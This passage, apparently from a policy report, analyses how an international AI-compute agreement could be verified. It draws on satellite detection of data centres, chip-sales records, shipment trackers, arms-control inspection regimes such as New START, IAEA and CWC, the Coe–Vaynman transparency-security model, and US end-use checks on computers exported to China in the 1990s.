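Thermal images have the same limitation. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a satellite image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show which chillers and transformers were working and which parts of the site were idle. The site uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, about four times the estimate for Horinger. But it belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and heat alone doesn't distinguish bitcoin mining from AI. For evidence of Horinger's purpose, Cottier and Bye rely on documents in which Huawei describes servers designed mainly to train and run large models.

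Rules about outdoor equipment are much easier to check from above than rules about equipment indoors. By April 2025, aerial photographs had shown 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, where the Federation of American Scientists says permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. A rival state such as China, however, can close its airspace to foreign planes, so satellites are a more dependable way to monitor it.

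### Small and hidden sites

Most of the largest sites are easy to spot. Epoch AI estimates that by December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database had reached 86 sites in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The capacity it doesn't cover includes many sites below 100 MW, which together could matter a great deal.

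Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, which they estimate is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cite a test of Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site a tenth that size can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit is based on this single public study. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they are unlikely to do well enough for the strictest proposal in the comparison, which would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

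Electricity records do not easily distinguish data centres from smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, since all of them draw a high, steady load day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. Foreign analysts would also need the local power company's help to get the records, or would have to steal them.

A government that wants to hide a data centre has more options. Wasil and colleagues mention building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, and placing the site inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a hidden site might not need the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would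 be difficult.

A clause modelled on Article XII could forbid most of these tricks, but copying its wording wouldn't be enough. The ABM Treaty's ban on concealment did not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Under the 1972 wording, a state could keep building such data centres and truthfully say it had always built them that way. An AI agreement would need to require data centres to have some visible feature, or states to declare every large site.

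Sales records offer another way to look for hidden chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) on chip ownership combines Nvidia's statements about its biggest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' reported capital spending. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They think researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster, though a very high one. Baker and colleagues also propose examining the records of companies that supply other specialised data centre components.

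These records are weakest for China, where American officials most want them. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that the biggest tenant of China's data centres publishes no American-style annual report, and that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. They estimate it at more than 24 gigawatts for data centres of all kinds, though they also sell the data behind that figure. Export denial probably makes the records less complete, because Chinese firms that turn to Huawei or smugglers instead of buying openly from Nvidia do not appear in Nvidia's sales records.

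### Where whistleblowers belong

Wasil and colleagues sort ten ways of checking an AI agreement into three groups, according to whose cooperation each needs.

- **National technical means** need no approval from the suspected state. The group contains remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Access-dependent methods** need that state's permission. They are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
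- **Hardware-dependent methods** need an agreement on chip design that includes the main manufacturers. They are location tracking and chips that report forbidden uses.

The first group is far broader than the satellites and sensors that arms-control negotiators had in mind, and whistleblowers fit it badly. An engineer can contact a foreign embassy without her government's approval, but Wasil and colleagues recognise that a determined government could stop employees from doing so, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy. Foreign officials can't hold those interviews inside a country that doesn't admit them. The paper also lists interviews with key staff as part of inspections of AI developers, which are access-dependent.

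The precedent for rewarding whistleblowers is domestic. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays and protects people who report financial misconduct, and three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million between them. That programme works because the government with power over the whistleblowers wants their reports. An engineer who told Washington about a secret Chinese data centre could expect no such protection at home.

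It makes more sense to split whistleblowers into two categories. A secret informant is a human intelligence source, and Scher and Thiergart accordingly group whistleblowers with spies and leaks. If a state promises to let its engineers speak to an international inspectorate and not to punish them, the arrangement is cooperative verification. The distinction matters for drafting a treaty, because a clause like Article XII protects satellites but not informants. Baker and colleagues count intelligence as one of six layers of verification, but an agreement that also relied on insiders would need a separate promise not to punish them.

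Energy monitoring also requires permission only in some cases. A state could steal another country's grid data without permission, but would need it to install meters on that grid. It is less clear whose consent the hardware-dependent methods require, because chip-making countries could agree among themselves to track exported chips without the consent of the countries that buy them. Such tracking would then support a denial regime.

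### Trackers in the packaging

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China, according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). People in the server trade said that the trackers were usually in the packaging of servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro, according to BusinessDay's reprint of the story. Reuters couldn't establish how often investigators had used them. Investigators aimed to build cases against smugglers, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), and American law enforcement has used trackers in this way for decades, including on aircraft parts.

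This is unilateral monitoring in support of denial. A smuggler who finds the tracker and throws it away may be destroying evidence of a crime under American law, but breaks no agreement between the two governments. An Article XII clause probably wouldn't change that, because it protects only technical means that a state uses in line with generally recognised principles of international law. A satellite meets that test much more easily than a device foreign investigators have hidden in a company's goods.

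Trackers can show where a particular shipment went, which satellite images can't. But because trackers travel in the packaging, investigators may be able to follow the servers only as far as the warehouse where someone unpacks them.

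## How agreed inspection works and why states often refuse it

A hidden tracker can lead investigators to a warehouse, but an inspector with the host's permission can go inside and count what is there. Treaties usually grant that permission as one step in a sequence. States first commit to a limit and declare what they have, and inspectors then check the declarations on routine visits. If something looks wrong, another party may be able to demand an extra inspection. The parties then discuss the evidence in a joint commission or an international body and decide how to respond to any breach.

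### From a commitment to a penalty

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, followed most of this sequence. The *New START Treaty* allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. This made counting simpler, but a country could obey the limit and still have more than 1,550 weapons.

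Each country declared the numbers, types and locations of its weapons in a shared database and told the other about changes. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the host to mark every missile and bomber with a unique identifier, using its own technology, and to give the other side a list. If inspectors found a missile whose identifier wasn't on the list, they would know the declaration was wrong without examining the missile itself.

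Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The inspectors flew to an agreed point of entry and had up to four hours after landing to name the site they wanted to see. The host's escorts then controlled their travel. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The covers let inspectors count the warheads without seeing what they looked like.

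Sampling of this kind works because the host can't know in advance which missile the inspectors will choose. If a fifth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than declared, a single random check would have a 20% chance of exposing this, and ten checks in a year would have an 89% chance. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, ten checks would find one less than 10% of the time. American governments have accepted the risk of missing violations this small. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, they have called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

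New START gave inspectors no right to search a site that the host had never declared. For such sites, each country relied on its satellites, which the other had promised not to obstruct. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first START treaty, in force from 1994, went further and allowed short-notice inspections of suspect activities. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger still. Any member can request a *challenge inspection* of another, which can begin within 12 hours of notification and which the suspected state has no right to refuse.

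When New START inspectors and their escorts disagreed about the rules, each could put a statement in the inspection report. Larger disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where American and Russian officials both had to agree to any decision. The treaty set no penalty for a violation. A country that suspected cheating could complain in the commission, stop cooperating, or withdraw on three months' notice.

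### Three inspection systems compared

New START's inspectors worked for the rival government, while inspectors under the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties work for international organisations, which changes who learns what they find.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and other civilian plants to weapons. Its inspections and accounting of nuclear material are called *safeguards*. They became central to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In a 1967 document quoted in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a senior American official argued that safeguards were needed because other countries could often find a nuclear plant on their own but usually couldn't tell what went on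 inside it without inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits, investigate alleged violations, and watch members destroy their declared stockpiles.

| | New START | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention |
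|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty between two states | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the agency as inspector | A treaty open to all states |
| Reciprocity | Equal inspection rights for both sides | Unequal: five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the other members accept safeguards | The same ban and the same inspections for every member |
| Who sees the data | The other government; the public sees little beyond totals unless both agree | The agency, which reports to a board of 35 countries | The OPCW, which has a council of 41 members |
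| How the host protects secrets | It covers warheads, escorts inspectors and applies its own identifiers | Inspectors mostly visit nuclear plants, which hold few other military secrets | Limits on inspections, which chemical companies sought in order to protect trade secrets |
| Response to a breach | Talks in the joint commission, then countermeasures or withdrawal | The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council | Members can suspend some of the violator's rights |

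Neither international body can force a state to comply. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran had a secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations, and the agency reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to stricter limits and more extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues describe how this agreement broke down even though the inspections were working. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, so Iran lost the relief for which it had accepted the inspections. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept complying at first, but it gradually abandoned its commitments as the sanctions tightened.

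### How Russia withdrew its consent

New START inspections also depended on each government continuing to admit the other's officials. The United States and Russia jointly halted inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to The Republic, he said Russia couldn't admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. In response, the United States withheld its own data, refused Russian inspections and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

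Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but Washington could no longer check all of them. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't count the warheads on the missiles inside. The State Department detected no Russian breakout from the limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but the department said in its last three annual reports that it couldn't confirm Russia had kept to the warhead limit. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded that limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024.

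In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the two largest nuclear arsenals now have no legally binding limits.

No new agreement has followed. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington wants a "modernized" treaty, and Trump has said it should include China. In August, six months after the expiry, the United States and Russia were still not in dialogue on the subject, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's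 *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. It also gave no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse

Fear of secret cheating seems to explain why states keep arming when mutual restraint would be cheaper. A state could remove that fear by allowing inspections, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do so because inspectors learn more than whether the host is cheating. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to assure the other side without endangering the host.

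A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose that a state would gain 30 by cheating and lose 100 if the other side caught it. Inspectors then need at least a 30% chance of detecting a violation, because at 30% the expected loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating. Suppose also that the access they need would expose secrets worth 20 to the host, while mutual restraint would benefit the host by 15. The host would be 5 worse off by agreeing, so no deal is possible. If inspectors could reach the same 30% while exposing secrets worth only 10, the host would gain 5 and a deal would be possible.

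Coe and Vaynman's own model is a repeated bargaining game between a state that may arm and a state that may monitor it. In each round, the first state can try to arm at a cost of *k*, with a probability λ of success. If it fails, the other state has a probability τ of noticing the attempt. The first state will keep to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side represents the temptation to cheat. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if the other side caught and punished it, and δ discounts anything that arrives a round later. On the left, *S* is the extra value the deal creates, which the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because the weapons then become obvious, or if it fails and the monitors notice. Better monitoring raises τ, and Coe and Vaynman call the lowest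 τ that satisfies the inequality the *transparency requirement*.

The *security requirement* sets an upper limit on openness. The simplified example treats lost secrets only as a harm to the host, while the model also considers how the monitoring state might use what it learns. The host will refuse inspections if it expects them to improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

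Three outcomes are possible. If a state's own satellites and spies can meet the transparency requirement, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspections. If they need inspections and the host can safely allow them, an open deal is possible. If the necessary inspections would be too dangerous for the host, there is no deal.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host could keep increasing access until the other side was certain to detect any cheating. This holds even if the host could arm quickly and the other side could respond only slowly, since the other side would be no worse off militarily than without a deal. The argument assumes that enough access can always expose a violation, which is plausible for battleships but less so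 for biological weapons that someone can grow in a flask.

The security requirement is another reason to treat a refusal of inspections as weak evidence of cheating. In the proofs that accompany the paper, Coe and Vaynman point out that a state without a deal stays closed even when everyone already knows it is arming, to avoid giving its opponent an advantage in a conflict. Putin's stated reason for keeping American inspectors out fits this account well, though he may also have wanted to pressure Washington over Ukraine.

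### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races, starting with Iraq's after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, although it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. American intelligence couldn't establish from outside Iraq that the programmes had stopped and the weapons were gone. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

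Only very intrusive inspections could have settled whether Iraq was hiding weapons. Hussein's palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Hussein. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Recordings captured after the invasion show Hussein and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to Hussein's security, but senior American officials concluded that Iraq must be hiding weapons.

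Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full inspections, and the 2003 war wouldn't have happened. Their explanation of Iraq's refusal is persuasive, and they report that there is no evidence for the usual alternative, that Hussein was bluffing to deter Iran. But they seem too confident that the war would have been avoided. Washington was already trying to remove Hussein, and it might have continued even if inspectors had searched every palace and found nothing.

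The second case is the competition between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s. They limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without using inspectors, since battleships were hard to hide and took years to build. But they failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so outside observers couldn't have told who was complying.

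Inspections could have solved that problem. The victors of the First World War had supervised German disarmament closely, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. But Britain and the United States had secrets to protect, mostly about their own weaknesses. Britain didn't want inspectors at home because its stocks of war material had fallen, in the Admiralty's words, to "a dangerously low level". It had guaranteed France's security against Germany under the Treaty of Locarno, and ministers feared that France would stop trusting the guarantee if it saw how low those stocks were. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

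The third case, the Cold War, allows a closer comparison because the same two governments negotiated repeatedly. Most of their agreements covered weapons that each side could count by satellite. The exception Coe and Vaynman examine most closely is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of land-based missiles. These missiles were small and travelled on trucks, often at night, so satellites could lose track of them.

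In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and radar in American factories. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators settled on narrower inspections. Inspectors would have access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides understood that some violations might go undetected. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would therefore be embarrassing but not dangerous.

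The INF case is the best evidence for the theory. The weapons and the rivals were the same in both rounds, and a deal became possible when the inspections exposed less. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between and wanted better relations with the West, which may also have helped. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races they study account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused all of that spending.

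Coe and Vaynman suggest ways to ease the problem. An international inspectorate could see everything and report only whether the host was complying, provided both sides trusted it to be impartial and to keep spies out. UNSCOM did not achieve this in Iraq. Negotiators can also exclude the most sensitive sites. The 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might never have signed an agreement that covered those bases, since inspectors there could have identified targets for a future attack.

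### When weapons resemble civilian goods

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others, which Vaynman and Volpe explain with two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need more access to detect a violation. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

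| | Used for few purposes | Used for many purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian use** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits are possible if states watch from outside or restrict inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian use** | Intrusive inspections are necessary but tolerable, as with nuclear material | A "dead zone" where agreements nearly always fail, as with cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites |

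Nuclear technology shows why the second property matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants tend to be separate from everything else, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They raised no concern about military secrets beyond the nuclear programme, and recognised that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

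Limits on space weapons became harder to verify over time. When the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, American officials thought their own intelligence was enough to check compliance. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle wasn't a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might solve the detection problem, but that the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk".

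Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology has an arms-control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it.

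The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman's later paper with Volpe offers a different explanation. It notes that American satellites had already located the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but analysts couldn't tell military missiles from space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger. Better satellites and the clearer difference between missiles and space rockets probably both helped. The clearer difference matters for anyone designing an agreement, because states can choose to keep military and civilian equipment apart.

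Vaynman and Volpe predict that agreed inspection will fail for AI. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones from the outside, so inspectors would have to examine how the systems work. They expect states to refuse this because the same technology will be used throughout their armed forces and economies. They suggest that governments agree on how to use AI instead of limiting who has it, though states could then detect a violation only after it had done harm.

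This prediction goes beyond their data, which cover complete weapons and exclude components such as microprocessors. It also applies less well to some agreements researchers have proposed. If a treaty limited every training run above a certain size, inspectors would need to know only the size of the run, not whether the model was for military or commercial use. The second problem would remain, because an intelligence agency may later use a data centre that now trains commercial models.

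### Three inspections or seven

Even when both sides accept inspections in principle, they have to agree on how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

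Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that neither number came from a scientific calculation and that both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. A simple calculation supports this view. If one of fifty suspicious tremors in a year were a bomb, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. Either figure could be far too low or quite sufficient, depending on how well seismologists could pick out the most suspicious tremors and how much a cheater feared exposure. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They never reached agreement, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

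Political opponents can exploit this kind of uncertainty. Drawing on political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, Daley gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and called the ban unverifiable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and contain the explosion without anyone noticing. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, for instance over how large a secret training run an agreement must be able to detect.

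He argues mainly that better monitoring can also mean better spying. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint body check their records of chip use. To confirm that a run was within its declared size, the body might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing capacity, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. An analyst who compared even a series of brief compliance reports with satellite images and electricity use might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments. AI makes such comparisons easier, and a government has to assume that its rival will keep the data and analyse them again with better tools.

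Daley thinks this can set off a vicious circle. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. He doesn't measure how strong this effect would be, and the INF negotiations show that it can also be reversed, because a better-designed sensor let inspectors see less and still satisfied both governments.

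Daley's proposed remedy has the same aim. He wants monitoring systems to have *filterability*, meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Engineers are working on confidential methods of this kind for AI chips, but Daley cautions that nobody has shown they would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. They would also protect only the information that passes through the agreed channels. Rules about the inspector's equipment would not stop a government from combining an inspector's narrow report with what its own satellites and spies had found.

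## American checks on computers exported to China

A government can refuse an export on its own, but it can't check on exported goods unless the buyer's country lets inspectors in. The United States ran into this problem in the 1990s, when Congress ordered officials to visit powerful American computers in China and the Chinese government refused to let them in.

Officials call such a visit an *end-use check*. In a pre-licence check, they assess before shipment whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, they establish where the goods are and, as far as possible, what the buyer does with them.

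### A law that required every visit

In 1996 the Clinton administration dropped the licence requirement for most computers sold to civilian buyers, and left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian. According to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), companies then shipped several fast computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China.

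The Chinese case probably involved a Sun Microsystems computer described in the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*. A Hong Kong dealer sold the machine to a Chinese scientific institute in December 1996, but it went instead to an institute in Changsha. When American officials asked about the Changsha institute, China's trade ministry denied that the institute had military ties. The ministry later reported that no such institute existed and that the real buyer was a company with links to the military. Sun got the computer back in November 1997. The ministry maintained that it had only helped two private parties clear up a misunderstanding.

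The law Congress passed that month covered exports of computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to fifty countries of concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. That speed was high at the time, but one Nvidia H200 chip now performs about a million times as many operations per second, though on shorter numbers. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling such a computer, and needed a licence if any of five agencies objected within ten days. The department also had to visit every one of these computers after delivery, even if the sale had not needed a licence.

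The notification rule did not require foreign consent. By March 1999 exporters had given notice of 938 proposed sales, and agencies had objected to 101. The department licensed 16 of those, refused six and returned the rest without a decision, which also blocked those sales.

*Title 50* of the U.S. Code makes the US Secretary of Commerce responsible for verification, but no American law could oblige China to allow the visits. Congress seems to have foreseen some failures, because it required the Secretary to explain in detail why officials had not checked a computer, for every such case.

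### What a visitor could find out

Two-agent teams from Washington and commercial officers at American embassies made most of the visits. The teams spent two or three weeks in a country or region. According to GAO, the department told both groups to note the computer's serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it. If the buyer had resold it, they were to ask for the new address. They were also to ask who could use it remotely and for what purpose, judge whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site, and look for signs that the armed forces or a weapons programme was involved.

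A serial number is good evidence of where a computer is, but a visitor's other observations are only weak evidence of what it does. A visitor who sees an engineering company's computer running an engineering program doesn't know what it ran the night before. In *Export Controls*, his Senate testimony for GAO, Harold Johnson (2000) reported that American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. A computer two or three times the threshold could therefore do serious military work while staying where the buyer had promised to keep it.

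Energy Department officials told GAO that a buyer could easily hide how it was using a computer. Inspectors could find out by examining the machine's internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive and would take expert analysis. The officials who made the visits had no specific computer training, according to the House Select Committee.

The Commerce Department could also require a buyer to keep usage logs, have an independent consultant audit them every quarter, and accept inspections at short notice. But its officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits, and did no remote monitoring. They considered compliance the exporter's responsibility. The exporter knew the machine well but had an interest in keeping its customer.

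### One visit in China

In the law's first year, American companies exported 390 computers that officials had to visit. They completed checks on 104.

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| All others | 35 | 9 | 26% |

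Outside China, officials checked only 103 of 199 computers, partly because the department had scheduled many of the remaining visits for the following year. The checks in China fell short because officials had trouble getting access.

Of the 190 computers in China that nobody had checked, 105 had left the United States before June 1998, when the two governments reached an arrangement on visits. China refused to apply the arrangement to earlier shipments, citing sovereignty. It had given the same reason for refusing American requests since the early 1980s, according to the House Select Committee. The committee observed that these refusals had done China little harm because the United States kept approving more exports.

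Another 82 computers were exported after the arrangement but weren't covered by it. China allowed visits only for computers with an end-user certificate, a document in which its trade ministry confirmed who was buying the goods and for what. These computers hadn't needed an American licence, and American rules hadn't required their exporters to get a certificate. Requests to visit the last three computers were still pending.

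The department told GAO that asking to visit computers that had arrived before the arrangement or without a certificate would be "futile" and a poor use of its staff. GAO replied that the law required the visits anyway. The department was surely right that it couldn't force China to allow them. But the 82 computers without certificates, more than 40% of those unchecked in China, lacked them partly because of a gap in the department's own rules. It closed the gap only for computers shipped after 11 February 1999. Even with certificates, there might not have been many visits, since the Chinese office that issued them reportedly had a staff of five.

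All 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning that officials had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. That total excludes the most worrying case, a check outside China that was still open. Officials had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, and the department was investigating. They had found no similar sale in China, but this is very weak evidence that none took place, because they had seen only one computer there.

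The department disliked the whole law. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999), Under Secretary William Reinsch called the visits an example of "good intentions leading to wasteful government expense". Officials had found that more than half of the computers were in utilities, communications companies and financial firms, and Reinsch wanted to choose riskier buyers to visit instead. His objection to visiting every bank was reasonable, but it didn't address the problem in China, where American officials couldn't choose which buyers to visit.

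Congress considered using exports as leverage. *H.R. 1962*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have stopped exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS until officials had made every visit required for the law's first months. The law as printed in the U.S. Code contains no such ban. Congress changed the law so that the visit threshold would rise with the notification threshold. That threshold reached 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000, and officials planned to raise it to 12,500 that August. As ordinary computers became faster, fewer exports required a visit.

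### What China agreed to in 1998 and 2004

The June 1998 arrangement wasn't legally binding, and it left China in control of the checks. According to Johnson, China treated each American request as one it could refuse, and it decided when any visit took place. A Chinese ministry would conduct the visit, and American commercial officers could attend only if the Chinese government invited them. China would not allow a visit more than six months after a computer arrived.

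The six-month limit was a serious weakness. A buyer planning to pass a computer on to the armed forces could keep it at the declared address for half a year and then move it without risking a visit. The House Select Committee called the terms "wholly inadequate". A Commerce official told the committee that, in practice, the Chinese ministry carried out the checks with the American commercial attaché present. This was better than a report from the ministry alone, although the attaché attended as a guest.

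American checks also had problems outside China. GAO concluded in *Export Controls* (2004) that post-shipment visits gave only limited assurance that buyers were using dual-use goods properly. According to the Arms Control Association, officials had carried out 428 visits in countries of concern over three years, compared with nearly 7,700 approved shipments, and often didn't know which conditions applied to the goods they were checking.

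In April 2004 the two governments agreed on new procedures. In its annual report for that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was greater confidence that the intended recipients were using American goods as intended. It also expected the understanding to increase exports to China. By October, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), American teams were making visits on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions.

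Kenneth Juster, who then ran BIS, said openly that only countries that gave American officials the access they needed could expect more flexible licensing. This offer was more credible than the one the department made in the 1990s, when sales to China grew whether or not officials could visit.

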